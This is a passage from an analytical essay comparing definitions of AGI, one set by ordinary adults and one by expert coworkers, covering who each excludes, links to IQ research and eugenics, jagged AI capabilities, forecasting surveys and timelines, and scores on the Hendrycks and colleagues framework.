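The U.S. Census Bureau's *About 13.1 Percent Have a Master’s, Professional Degree or Doctorate* (2019) reports that 4.5 million Americans aged 25 or over held a doctorate in 2018. *Educational attainment in the United States* gives the share as 2.03 percent. If "PhDs or experts" meant only people with doctorates, Aschenbrenner's reference group would leave out about 98 percent of American adults.

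A doctorate is only a proxy for expertise, though. A master electrician, an experienced midwife and a senior programmer may all be experts without one, so the share of people who are experts is larger than the share with doctorates. How much larger depends on which occupations are thought to have experts. Millions of people would meet the expert-level definition if it requires one expert's knowledge, but nobody would if it requires the combined knowledge of all experts.

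*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, sets the standard for AGI as the "versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". "Well-educated" could mean having at least a bachelor's degree. In 2024, 40.1 percent of American women aged 25 and over and 37.1 percent of men had one, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases New Educational Attainment Data* (2025). Weighting these figures by the head counts in WIA Report's *Women Continue to Outpace Men in Overall Educational Attainment* gives about 39 percent of all adults in that age group, so about three in five would be outside the reference group under this interpretation.

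Some people without degrees would do well on the tests, and many graduates would not. If matching a well-educated adult means reaching the graduate median in all ten domains, the model suggests that at most about one graduate in eleven would pass. The share might be smaller because graduates vary less in overall ability than the whole population does, which weakens the correlation between their scores in different domains.

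Under OpenAI's charter, an AGI must outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which no person has ever done. In an online debate, one side similarly suggested that an AI is certainly AGI if it can replace more than half of the jobs that people do. The other side objected that no one has ever been able to do half of all jobs, let alone better than the average worker. On this view, the proposal describes a superintelligence, and a general intelligence like a human's would not qualify.

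A reader disagreed and was fairly confident that they could do more than half of all jobs after about three weeks of training, if they understood every language. Many people work as cashiers, office administrators or assembly line workers, and the reader thought these jobs were not that hard to learn. Someone else pointed out that it depends on how one counts, because the reader could probably do the jobs that half of all workers have, but probably not half of the occupations in an official classification.

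The share of work a person can do can depend heavily on whether we count jobs, occupations or wages. Suppose an economy has 100 workers. Sixty are cashiers or warehouse packers and earn $30,000 each. The other 40 work in eight different professions and earn $80,000 each. Someone who could be either a cashier or a packer could do 60 percent of the jobs, but only 20 percent of the occupations. Measured by wages, this person could do 36 percent of the work. The charter's phrase "economically valuable" suggests counting by wages, which makes the standard harder to meet than counting jobs would for someone whose skills are common and badly paid.

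The effect of allowing a month of training also depends on whether we count jobs or occupations. Without training, most people can do their own job and perhaps a few like it. After a month, they might be able to do a large share of all jobs, because so many workers are in occupations that people learn quickly. The share of occupations they could do would rise much less, since a month is far too short to learn surgery or structural engineering.

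A month's training also produces only a beginner. The reader with three weeks' practice might be an acceptable cashier, but would probably be slower than an experienced one. That would be good enough for Nilsson's employment test. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) quotes him as counting jobs that machines could do "acceptably". It would not be good enough under OpenAI's charter, because an acceptable cashier doesn't outperform other cashiers. The claim that an ordinary person could do half of all jobs is therefore plausible only if one counts workers, allows training and accepts beginners.

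### Whether a definition can exclude most people

Some people think a definition of general intelligence must be wrong if most people don't meet it. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, the essay that proposed the grades of baby, weak and strong AGI, makes this argument. People are the standard examples of general intelligence, and a definition should fit the standard examples, just as a definition of "bird" should include sparrows as well as eagles.

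The participant in the jobs debate who made the objection reached the same conclusion after collecting 18 possible definitions of AGI, several of them deliberately silly. One required a system to write a bestselling book, another to beat a human lawyer in court, and another to do "any intellectual task that a human being can". The vast majority of people would fail almost all 18, and the participant could not think of anyone who would meet the "any intellectual task" definition.

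Shane Legg made a similar complaint in 2023. Marcus quotes him as saying that some people now wanted to set the bar "so high that most humans wouldn't pass it", and that this showed how much progress AI had made. At the time, Legg defined AGI as AI with "better than typical human performance" on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do.

Most people would probably fail that too. In the model with correlated abilities, 9 percent of adults beat the median in all ten. If "virtually all" means at least nine out of ten, the share rises to 18 percent. Legg had chosen easy tasks, but he still excluded most of the people he wanted to include because he required better than typical performance on nearly all of them. His later definition of minimal AGI, reported by The Decoder, avoids much of this problem because it requires only that the system can do the tasks.

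Marcus replied to Legg that people hold machines to a different standard than humans. Humans are bad at multiplying long numbers, but nobody would buy a calculator that was only better than the average human, because a calculator has to be right every time. Marcus said that Legg had lowered the standard, and that an artificial general intelligence should do what people ask when it can, decline when it can't, and be able to tell the difference.

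This is a good description of a useful product, but reliability is different from intelligence. People who make mistakes in long multiplication still have general intelligence, which a calculator lacks even if it never makes a mistake. An AI could therefore match ordinary people and still disappoint its buyers. A bank can tolerate one clerk who makes occasional errors, but it would worry more about a program that made the same error at every branch.

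Marcus also thought Legg had lowered the standard for AGI. About a year and a half earlier, Marcus had defined AGI as flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to human intelligence or beyond it, and he says this caused no controversy when he and Legg discussed the term. He had also offered Elon Musk a bet on when AGI would arrive, using five criteria, only three of which ordinary untrained people could meet. This is decent evidence that people in the field then expected more of AGI than Legg's later wording required. But "comparable to human intelligence" doesn't specify which humans either, and a typical adult presumably meets that standard.

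Most of Marcus's examples of what AI could not do in 2023 were also ordinary abilities, such as coping with unusual situations on the road, answering questions about a film and learning a game's rules from a short explanation. A supporter of the human-level definition could use them all. On these examples, the two men disagreed less about what AGI should be able to do than about how close AI was to doing it.

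Another reply to the exclusion argument is that "AGI" is a name for a milestone in technology, not for something that people must have. Running a mile in under four minutes is a useful milestone partly because only a tiny share of runners have ever done it, and nobody concludes that the rest can't run. Ajeya Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence discussed AGI as a technological milestone in January 2026, when it called for clearer milestones.

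Keep the Future Human does the same with its "full" AGI. It asks readers to imagine the ten most knowledgeable and competent people they know combined into one person who also speaks 100 languages and never gets tired. The definition is meant to pick out a level of ability at which AI could have large effects on society, not to describe a person. In his argument from hiring, Todd also bases the standard on what an AI could be used for, so it doesn't matter to him that most people couldn't do most jobs.

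One response to the essay reversed its title, arguing that a definition sucks if it *includes* most humans, because nearly everything interesting that humanity does requires abilities most humans lack. It also argued that "AGI" had meant something more powerful than current AI for 15 years before language models. That is true of much of the writing about AI risk, but less true of how the researchers who popularized the term used it.

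The exclusion argument is convincing against a theory of what general intelligence *is*. Such a theory has to explain why an ordinary shopkeeper has general intelligence, and a test that the shopkeeper fails can't explain that. The argument has little force against a milestone. But people who adopt a demanding milestone can't then conclude, as many of them like to, that a program lacks general intelligence because it hasn't reached that milestone. A program's failure to discover new physics doesn't show that it lacks general intelligence, because the shopkeeper hasn't discovered any either.

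### Children, unschooled adults and people with disabilities

Children fail nearly every definition based on results. An eight-year-old can't do most jobs, and according to Scientific American, Gopnik thinks children's rapidly growing and changing minds make them poor long-term planners. Yet people often compare AI with a child to explain what it is missing. *A bad definition of AGI*, a critique of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, says language models are in some important sense "shallow, compared to a human twelve year old". The comparison was made with GPT-5 in mind, a 2025 model that knew vastly more than any twelve-year-old, so it must be about something other than knowledge.

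Children easily qualify under definitions based on learning, and also under Chilson and Schwitzgebel's account, in which a generally intelligent being can reach many different goals in many different settings. A child who can persuade her parents to delay bedtime, build a den and find a friend's house has shown some of that range.

Adults with little schooling have a different problem, because the tests often measure schooling as well as intelligence. Burnell and colleagues would compare AI only with adults who have at least the equivalent of a high school diploma, and about one American adult in ten had no diploma in 2018. The restriction is practical, since the tests rely heavily on reading. But someone who can't read might fail a written reasoning test without being poor at reasoning.

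Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, who looks for human generality in everyday activities such as bargaining at a local market, raising children and managing a household's money. Some adults who never went to school do all of these very well. The choice of tasks can therefore determine whether an unschooled farmer or a young lawyer seems more intelligent, even if the tester never meant to compare them.

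People with cognitive disabilities are the hardest case for the human-level definition. A standard based on what most people can do excludes some people by design. A system fails Legg's test for minimal AGI if there is a single task that people can typically do and it can't. By the same rule, someone with severe memory loss would fail, and perhaps someone with dyslexia would too, even if they lived independently and had good judgment.

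Passing such a test would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but failing it doesn't show that general intelligence is absent. A strict test can still be useful for machines, because searching for odd gaps is a sensible way to check a new kind of system. It would be a bad way to decide whether a person has general intelligence, because how the person lives gives us much better evidence.

Disability scholars add that testers often misread the evidence. In *To Regulate Artificial Intelligence Effectively, We Need to Confront Ableism* (2024), disability policy researcher Ian Moura writes that people often take a stutter as a sign of an unfinished thought and a spelling mistake as a sign of low intelligence. They assume that a person who can't speak has nothing to communicate, and they distrust messages from people who use communication devices. Yet many of the same people quickly accepted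 that ChatGPT was intelligent because it wrote fluently. Moura thinks we are more willing to believe that a computer can communicate than to believe the same of a person who communicates in an unusual way.

Moura does not measure how common this double standard is, and Chen and colleagues would dispute the claim that language models only imitate intelligent writing. But the point about evidence applies whoever is right about the models. If fluent language makes people overestimate a machine, a lack of it can make them underestimate a person, so tests based mostly on text will be unfair in both directions.

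The testing conditions can be unequal as well. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report that disability advocates criticize standard intelligence tests for ignoring how disabled people perform within a wider social context. Someone might manage a home well with a written schedule and a weekly visit from a support worker, but do badly alone in an examination room. Testers routinely give an AI model a harness, and if they count it as part of the system, to be consistent they should let people use their own aids too.

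### The debt to IQ research

Psychologists use "intelligence" in two senses: the mental abilities that people share, such as understanding language or planning ahead, and, in IQ research, the differences between people. The factor *g* belongs to the second sense because it summarizes how differences on one test correlate with differences on another. If everyone had exactly the same abilities, there would be no differences for *g* to summarize, but nobody would be less intelligent in the first sense.

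The human-level definition mainly treats intelligence as something all humans share, while the phrase "as smart as PhDs" treats it as something that varies between people. *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) describes a crucial shift from the first idea to the second. Earlier thinkers often wrote of a faculty, such as "mind", that all humans have equally, at least at birth. Later thinkers wrote of a faculty that some people have more of than others, and many used it to justify claims about who should rule.

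Cave traces this use of intelligence to Aristotle, who argued that people without reason were slaves by nature. European colonial powers revived the argument centuries later. In 1869 Francis Galton, who also invented the word "eugenics", tried to show that mental ability was hereditary and determined success in life. In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet created a test to find children who needed special education. American psychologists who supported eugenics soon used it to rank everyone, which Binet had not designed it to do. During World War I, they and their colleagues tested 1.75 million army recruits. One of them, Carl Brigham, used the results to claim that some races were innately less intelligent, but later admitted that the analysis was baseless.

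Some critics think that AGI has inherited this history. In the best-known version of the argument, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the values behind much of the effort to build AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement, and that the movement's racism, classism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among people working toward AGI. DAIR, the institute that Gebru founded, summarizes their argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

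Gebru and Torres link AGI to eugenics through transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves radically. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed this idea. Gebru and Torres group it with six related movements under the acronym TESCREAL. According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they also trace the movements' preoccupation with IQ to the first eugenicists. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru says she had expected a subtle connection and was surprised to find "a direct link". She gives the example of Goertzel, who wanted AGI to lead to superhuman minds.

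In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan replies that Torres too often treats people who hold one of these beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI without wanting to enhance anyone. Brennan accepts that the label can help outsiders see assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share, but doesn't accept that those people have one ideology. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, themselves critics of AGI, warn that skeptics such as Gebru and Torres risk treating a varied field as more uniform than it is.

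The origins of a definition don't show whether it is accurate, though they can explain why people find it attractive. A person could hope for a post-human future and still define AGI sensibly, and Goertzel's own definition didn't rank humans. The influence of IQ research is easier to demonstrate because it appears in the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of the study of IQ-type tests. They describe the theory as the most empirically validated model of human cognition.

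Whether that is a problem depends partly on the science. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* gives a good deal of evidence for *g*. *g* predicts school achievement, job performance and health, and separately designed sets of tests produce versions of it that agree almost perfectly. But the paper explains that this evidence establishes only a statistical pattern. Many separate abilities that overlap or help one another develop could produce the same pattern without any single faculty of general intelligence. Cave takes no side on the science, but says the history of abuse does not discredit intelligence testing as a whole.

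Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a different criticism, which would stand even if every IQ test were free of bias. "Intelligent" is what philosophers call a thick concept, because it both describes someone and praises them, as "healthy" and "brave" do. Choosing which abilities count as intelligence therefore also means choosing which abilities to value. They also point out that some people are more versatile than others, and that definitions which assume versatility don't account for this. The criticism applies to both definitions of AGI, since each depends on a choice of tasks. Some choices are still better than others, since a list that includes cooking a meal and calming a child describes human abilities better than one made up entirely of exam questions.

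*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists "Normalized Exclusion" among six traps that discussion of AGI makes worse. It also recommends that researchers be more specific about their goals. Both camps could do this without changing their standards, for example by writing "AI that can do the work of a contract lawyer" and leaving out the word "intelligence".

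### Intelligence and moral worth

The most serious fear is that a ranking of intelligence will become a ranking of people's worth. Quinn (2026) reviews *Disabling Intelligences*, a book by Rua Williams, who studies technology and disability. Williams says that eugenics divided worthy from unworthy life, and that the project of AI is now producing "a separation between worthy and unworthy minds".

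The fear has some basis. Sterilization and segregation programs used intelligence tests in the twentieth century. Torres mentions *Should the Baby Live?*, a 1980s book in which the philosopher Peter Singer and a co-author defended infanticide for some severely disabled newborns. Philosophers still argue about whether certain mental capacities give a being a stronger claim to life.

Both definitions of AGI describe what a system can do, and neither implies anything about how much a person matters without a further moral premise. The premise that more intelligent beings matter more has consequences that very few people would accept. It implies that a professor's life matters more than a cashier's, and that an AI would matter more than nearly everyone alive if it ever met the coworker definition in every field. Newborn babies meet neither definition, and hospitals still care for them.

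However, the human-level definition is more likely to cause offense, although it excludes far fewer people. It is meant to describe the intelligence that people have, so anyone it leaves out has more reason to object. If the coworker definition only names a milestone, it implies nothing about those who fall short, and most people don't mind being unable to do a chemist's job. Supporters of the human-level definition can avoid the objection by saying that the ordinary adult is a convenient reference point for testing machines, and that a person doesn't have to reach it to have general intelligence.

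## Whether the two definitions would be met at the same time

For years, many people expected AI to surpass experts soon after it surpassed ordinary adults, so the choice between the two definitions seemed to make only a small difference to the date of AGI.

### One ladder

This expectation comes from picturing intelligence as a ladder on which every mind has a place. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) illustrates it with an invented scale on which rats score 10, chimps 30, the "village idiot" 60, average humans 100 and Einstein 200. Nick Bostrom described a similar progression in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote. A machine reaches rough parity with a human, later matches all of humanity combined, and eventually becomes far more intelligent than that. Aschenbrenner also uses a ladder when he compares language models to preschoolers, high schoolers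 and PhDs.

If abilities can be ranked on a single scale, with experts above ordinary people, AI has to meet the human-level definition first, because a system that can do an expert's work can also do whatever an ordinary person can. How soon it then meets the coworker definition depends on how far above ordinary people experts are on that scale.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that ordinary and exceptional human intelligence are very close together. In *My Childhood Role Model*, he drew a line with a mouse, a chimp, a village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, with a long empty stretch to the right. He reasoned that the two humans have the same brain parts, such as a prefrontal cortex and a cerebellum, and differ at most by minor genetic adjustments, while a chimp's brain differs much more in design. He wrote that the gap between the two people looks large to us only because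 we deal with no other kind of mind, and that a chimp couldn't tell them apart. Bostrom used the same comparison in his book. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he objected that Einstein "should be way off on the right".

Some people concluded from the similarity of human brains that AI would cross the human range almost as soon as it entered it. This assumes that when two brains are similar, engineers can easily get from the level of one to the level of the other. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* points out that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, yet nobody thought AI was about to pass living people when it passed the level of a dead one. Harmful mutations could also make people differ in intelligence even if a better brain is very hard to build, because breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse,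 whether or not adding a random part would improve it.

### How long machines took to cross the human range

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, also looked at how quickly machines had improved at particular tasks. According to its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the first complete chess program, in 1957, probably played like a human beginner, with an Elo rating of about 800. Computers then took 49 years to overtake the best human. Deep Blue won its match against Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't show which player is stronger overall. In 2006 the program Rybka was rated 2902, when the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851.

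Go programs took at least 30 years to cross the range of human skill. Grace estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) that programs were better than beginners by 1987, and they reached the top human level in 2017. The table also includes checkers (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*), the strategy video game StarCraft (an overview by AI Impacts), and photograph labeling (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, 2020).

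| Task | First attempt to beginner | Beginner to best human |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 0 years | 49 years (1957–2006) |
| Go | Under 19 years | Over 30 years (before 1987 to 2017) |
| Checkers | Under 10 years | About 38 years (1956–1994) |
| StarCraft | Not given | About 20 years, to high professional level |
| Labeling photographs | Over 14 years, to untrained human | 3 years, from untrained to trained human |

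In the three board games, programs reached beginner level much faster than they went from beginner to champion. Yudkowsky's diagram would suggest the opposite.

The gap between a beginner and a world champion is wider than the gap between the two definitions of AGI, though. A closer comparison is the gap between an average chess player, rated about 1500, and a professional, rated about 2200. From 1957 to 2006, the best program gained an average of 43 points a year. At that rate, it would have taken about 16 years to close that gap.

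AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* says board games may be unusual, and photographs are a clear exception. Practice also explains much of the difference between a beginner and a champion. One participant in an online discussion guessed that the median person could become a decent amateur at Go with enough training, which would make the range of human talent much narrower than the range of human performance. Yudkowsky could therefore be right about brains even though progress in the games took decades. But the coworker definition compares AI with people who have already trained, so the range of performance is the relevant one. If AGI meant the ability to learn, the difference between an ordinary person and an expert would be smaller.

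Yudkowsky later agreed that he had underestimated how long AI would take to go from seeming dull to seeming brilliant. He added that the change had still taken less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years.

### Jagged capabilities

Evidence from games suggests that the scale of ability is long, but language models cast doubt on whether there is a single scale. Their capabilities are jagged, meaning that a system surpasses experts at some tasks and fails at others that most people find easy. In early 2026, for example, Todd wrote that AI knew more languages than any human but was worse than almost everyone at managing a project that takes more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this "strange intelligence", in contrast to the familiar pattern of human abilities.

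Toner argues that AI's jaggedness, meaning that it is much better at some tasks than others, lets it meet some definitions of AGI before others. If AI had improved smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimp and then a human, it might have met all the definitions at roughly the same time, and nobody would have needed to choose between them. Serious people announced in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had arrived, while others thought it was at least a decade away. This disagreement only partly supports her argument, because some of those people may have agreed on the definition but disagreed about what AI could do.

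AI meets a definition that requires several abilities only when it acquires the last one. To illustrate her argument, suppose that AI learns to audit accounts in 2027, to remember instructions for months in 2029, and to follow what is going on in a busy kitchen in 2033. If a coworker needs only the first two abilities and an ordinary adult needs only the last two, AI meets the coworker definition in 2029 and the human-level definition in 2033. This order would be impossible if ordinary adults and expert coworkers were a lower and a higher level on a single scale of ability.

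Jaggedness makes a long gap possible but doesn't guarantee one, because the last ability AI gains may be one that both definitions require. If that ability were remembering instructions for months, and AI gained it in 2035, it would meet both definitions that year. Todd's list of AI's weaknesses from early 2026 includes two candidates: learning from experience over more than about a week, and knowing how confident to be. Both an accountant and a babysitter need these abilities.

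### The auditor and the home assistant

Two hypothetical AI systems have no bodies and communicate by voice and text. The first is an auditor at an accounting firm. It can spend three months on a client's accounts, ask for a missing ledger, notice a suspicious payment and defend its conclusions in a meeting. Its human colleagues consider it as good an auditor as any of them.

One of them takes the auditor home to help run the household. The recycling goes out every other Tuesday, the youngest child needs a packed lunch except on swimming days, and the dog gets its tablet only after it has eaten. The auditor can recite all these rules correctly. When the swimming lesson moves from Wednesday to Thursday, everyone in the house learns of it from a remark at breakfast, but a month later the auditor is still canceling Wednesday's lunch. It does no better in other households or with other unwritten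 routines.

The home assistant learns the routine in two days. It notices that the lesson has moved, works out a fair schedule for the bathroom, plans a cheap weekend away, and can do the other things that ordinary people do. But it would understand a company's accounts no better than most adults would, and it wouldn't become an auditor even after years of training.

The auditor meets the coworker definition but not the human-level definition, at least if the latter requires an AI to do everything an ordinary person can. The home assistant meets only the human-level definition, so neither definition implies the other.

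The home assistant is plausible because millions of people have a similar mix of abilities. The auditor is harder to imagine because human auditors learned to follow a household's routine long before they learned accounting, and they use many of the same abilities at work. But developers can train a machine on these skills in any order, and they have far more records of office work than of conversations at home.

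One objection is that a real colleague has to learn on the job, and an auditor that can learn a new client's filing system should also be able to learn a family's routine. That depends on whether learning is one skill or several, which nobody has settled. A system might learn well from an office's emails and saved files but badly from the half-finished sentences in which a family changes its plans. But many offices also have unwritten rules, and the more of these a coworker has to learn, the harder it is to imagine that it would be hopeless in a home.

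A supporter of the human-level definition might also say that household routines are only a small part of ordinary life. If the definition requires most ordinary abilities rather than all of them, the auditor might meet it. The auditor would fail this looser version only if it had many such weaknesses, and then it would be harder to believe that it was a good colleague.

### When the last weakness disappears

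Some people expect that the first AI with no ability below human level will already be superhuman at most things. They reason that AI is far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others, and will probably keep improving at all of them, so by the time its worst ability reaches human level, the others will be well past it.

A simple model shows how much this depends on how uneven an AI's abilities are. Suppose it has ten abilities that improve at the same rate and are spaced half a standard deviation of adult ability apart. (About two-thirds of adults are within one standard deviation of the average.) When the weakest reaches the level of the median adult, five of the ten are in the top 1 percent. About three adults in a million are still better than the AI at its strongest ability, so even that one isn't superhuman. If the abilities are a full standard deviation apart, seven are in the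 top 1 percent, and the AI is probably better than anyone alive at three. For the AI to be superhuman at *most* of them, its abilities would have to be even more uneven.

The abilities may not improve at the same rate, either. Companies have good reason to fix whatever annoys their customers most, which would bring the weak abilities closer to the strong ones. But AI already knows more languages than any human, and fixing its weaknesses won't reduce that lead. The claim therefore seems likely to be true of many abilities, but nobody has shown that it is true of most.

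An AI also needn't have superhuman ability to reach an *overall* human level. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that if intelligence formed a single scale, AI would have to pass the human point on its way up. But it could do so with strengths and weaknesses that balance out, without resembling a normal person. They agree with Schneider that AI could become superintelligent without first behaving like an ordinary human on ordinary tasks.

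They expect even the most capable systems to fail sometimes at things that seem obvious, and they don't think this would show a lack of general intelligence. A dolphin could just as wrongly conclude that humans lack general intelligence because we can't navigate by echolocation. If they are right, AI could meet a loose version of the human-level definition first, then the coworker definition, and the strict version of the human-level definition much later or never, even though human-level intelligence is supposedly the lower standard.

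### How the wording changes the forecast

In a survey from 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked when machines would reach two levels of ability. The first was being able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They received 170 responses from 549 invitations, and the median respondent gave even odds of such a machine by 2040. The second was greatly surpassing every human in most professions. The median estimate was a 10 percent chance of reaching it within two years of the first and a 75 percent chance within 30, so most respondents didn't expect AI to move quickly from the first level to the second.

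One expert replied that they could not say what a "typical human" was. Müller and Bostrom later thought they perhaps should have specified whether "most professions" meant most occupations or the occupations of most workers.

AI researchers in the much larger 2023 survey estimated both when machines would outperform humans at every task and when machines would fully automate labor. Sarma and colleagues report that the first median date had moved 13 years earlier since the 2022 survey and the second 48 years earlier, which shrank the gap between them from 104 years to 69. They think full automation has the later date because it also requires companies to put the machines to use. But they report that rewording a question can change the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, so some of the gap may come from how people read the questions.

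Even much more recent forecasts have generally underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with actual progress over the previous 18 months. The general public and the forecasters with the best records on world events underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

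The AI Futures Project, a group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, avoids some of the ambiguity by forecasting several milestones separately. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the earliest, the Automated Coder, as an AI that the leading company would keep for coding even if it had to fire its human software engineers. The Superhuman AI Researcher is a much higher bar, because a company would have to prefer it to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The last milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is close to Greenblatt's definition of AGI and could automate all white-collar work.

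| Milestone | What it requires | Latest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | The cognitive tasks that most people typically do | 50 percent by 2028 |
| Full AGI (Legg) | The whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories | Three to six years after minimal AGI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (AI Futures Project) | All of AI research, better than the best human team | Likely in 2027 |
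| TED-AI (AI Futures Project) | Virtually all tasks, better than top experts | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |

Legg's forecasts come from the interview that The Decoder reported. If minimal AGI arrived in 2028, he would expect full AGI between 2031 and 2034.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026). They assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. The most important evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues' simple extrapolations of recent trends put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Mowshowitz (2026) is more cautious, and in *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than half.

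None of AI Futures Project's milestones uses an ordinary adult as the standard. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* uses TED-AI as the working definition of AGI and mentions that a forecasting question about human-machine parity might resolve earlier. Someone who hears only that the group expects "AGI" soon could easily assume the wrong standard.

Forecasts differ because of the forecaster as well as the definition. Legg gives even odds that by 2028 AI will be able to do what most people do. Lifland and colleagues give similar odds of AI that is better than the top experts by about the same time. These forecasters differ at least as much as the two standards do. Forecasts also change quickly. In *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. By November, both thought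 the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

If they are right, AI might meet the two definitions close together. The time between two milestones depends on how fast AI improves as well as how far apart they are, and Mowshowitz expects a Superhuman AI Researcher to lead quickly to TED-AI because it would be used to build better AI. A gap that took chess programs 16 years to close might then take months. Automated researchers could also fix everyday weaknesses like the auditor's, but only if someone assigned them to, and a laboratory might care more about work such as chip design. A deliberate slowdown would lengthen the time between the two milestones.

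## How current AI does on what ordinary people can do

Legg's forecast of minimal AGI by 2028 implies that AI still can't do some things most people can. Those things have become harder to identify because AI now does well on many of the tests researchers designed to find them.

### Five minutes of conversation

The oldest of these tests is Turing's. In the 2025 version that GPT-4.5 passed, each judge chatted by text for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then decided which was the person. Judges who couldn't tell the difference would have picked the program half the time. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73 percent of the time.

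GPT-4.5's score above 50 percent suggests that the judges relied on misleading signs, such as a casual tone, not that the model is more human than a person. The researchers had told the model to play a particular kind of character, and it did much worse without that instruction.

The result shows that an AI can make small talk well enough to fool most people for a few minutes. Small talk is part of ordinary intelligence, but the judges could not find out whether the program would remember them the next day or could work an unfamiliar appliance. GPT-4.5 is also an old model. AGI Society's September 2026 comparison listed only evidence from earlier GPT models for this test and no result for GPT-6 Astra.

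### Ten abilities from psychology

*A Definition of AGI*, published by Hendrycks and colleagues in October 2025, covers much more than conversation. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which now underlies almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals. The theory describes a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities below those.

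Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory into ten domains, each weighted 10 percent. The example tasks below are simplified versions of theirs.

| Domain (10 points each) | Example task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
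| Mathematics | Solve problems in arithmetic, geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film after watching it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Remember the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
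| Visual processing | Recognize a shape after someone has rotated it | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, although companies had released many stronger models by then. Adam Khoja, one of the paper's co-authors, forecast with Laura Hiscott in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) that there was a 50 percent chance a public model would score above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. Khoja wrote in a later note that newer models had made him more confident in the forecast.

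GPT-5's total of 57 percent is the share of points it earned on the tasks, not the share of adults it beats or the fraction of a person's intelligence it has. Full marks are harder to get than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a score of 100 percent represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, not just someone with a college degree.

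The tasks include giving the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, describing the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and solving a problem that requires calculus. Most adults would lose points on all three, but they would easily remember whom they met yesterday. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. An ordinary person might therefore also score well below 100 percent, but for nearly the opposite reasons.

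*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the framework with taking its domains from an existing theory, so nobody can quietly drop a domain after seeing that a favored model does badly in it. But it also points out that covering many domains is different from coping with new conditions. The definition also doesn't specify whether it is enough for a system to do a task when prompted. An ordinary adult notices that the milk has run out without being asked, but a system that only answers questions could still get full marks.

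The equal weights are also hard to defend. Speed counts for as much as reasoning, and one of the speed tasks is to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. Someone bad at this would seem slow or clumsy, but hardly less intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable, and that their examples are in English and depend on culture.

### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

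Adding up the domain scores can also hide a serious weakness. A system with no long-term memory could still score 90 percent, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting all ten domain scores alongside the total.

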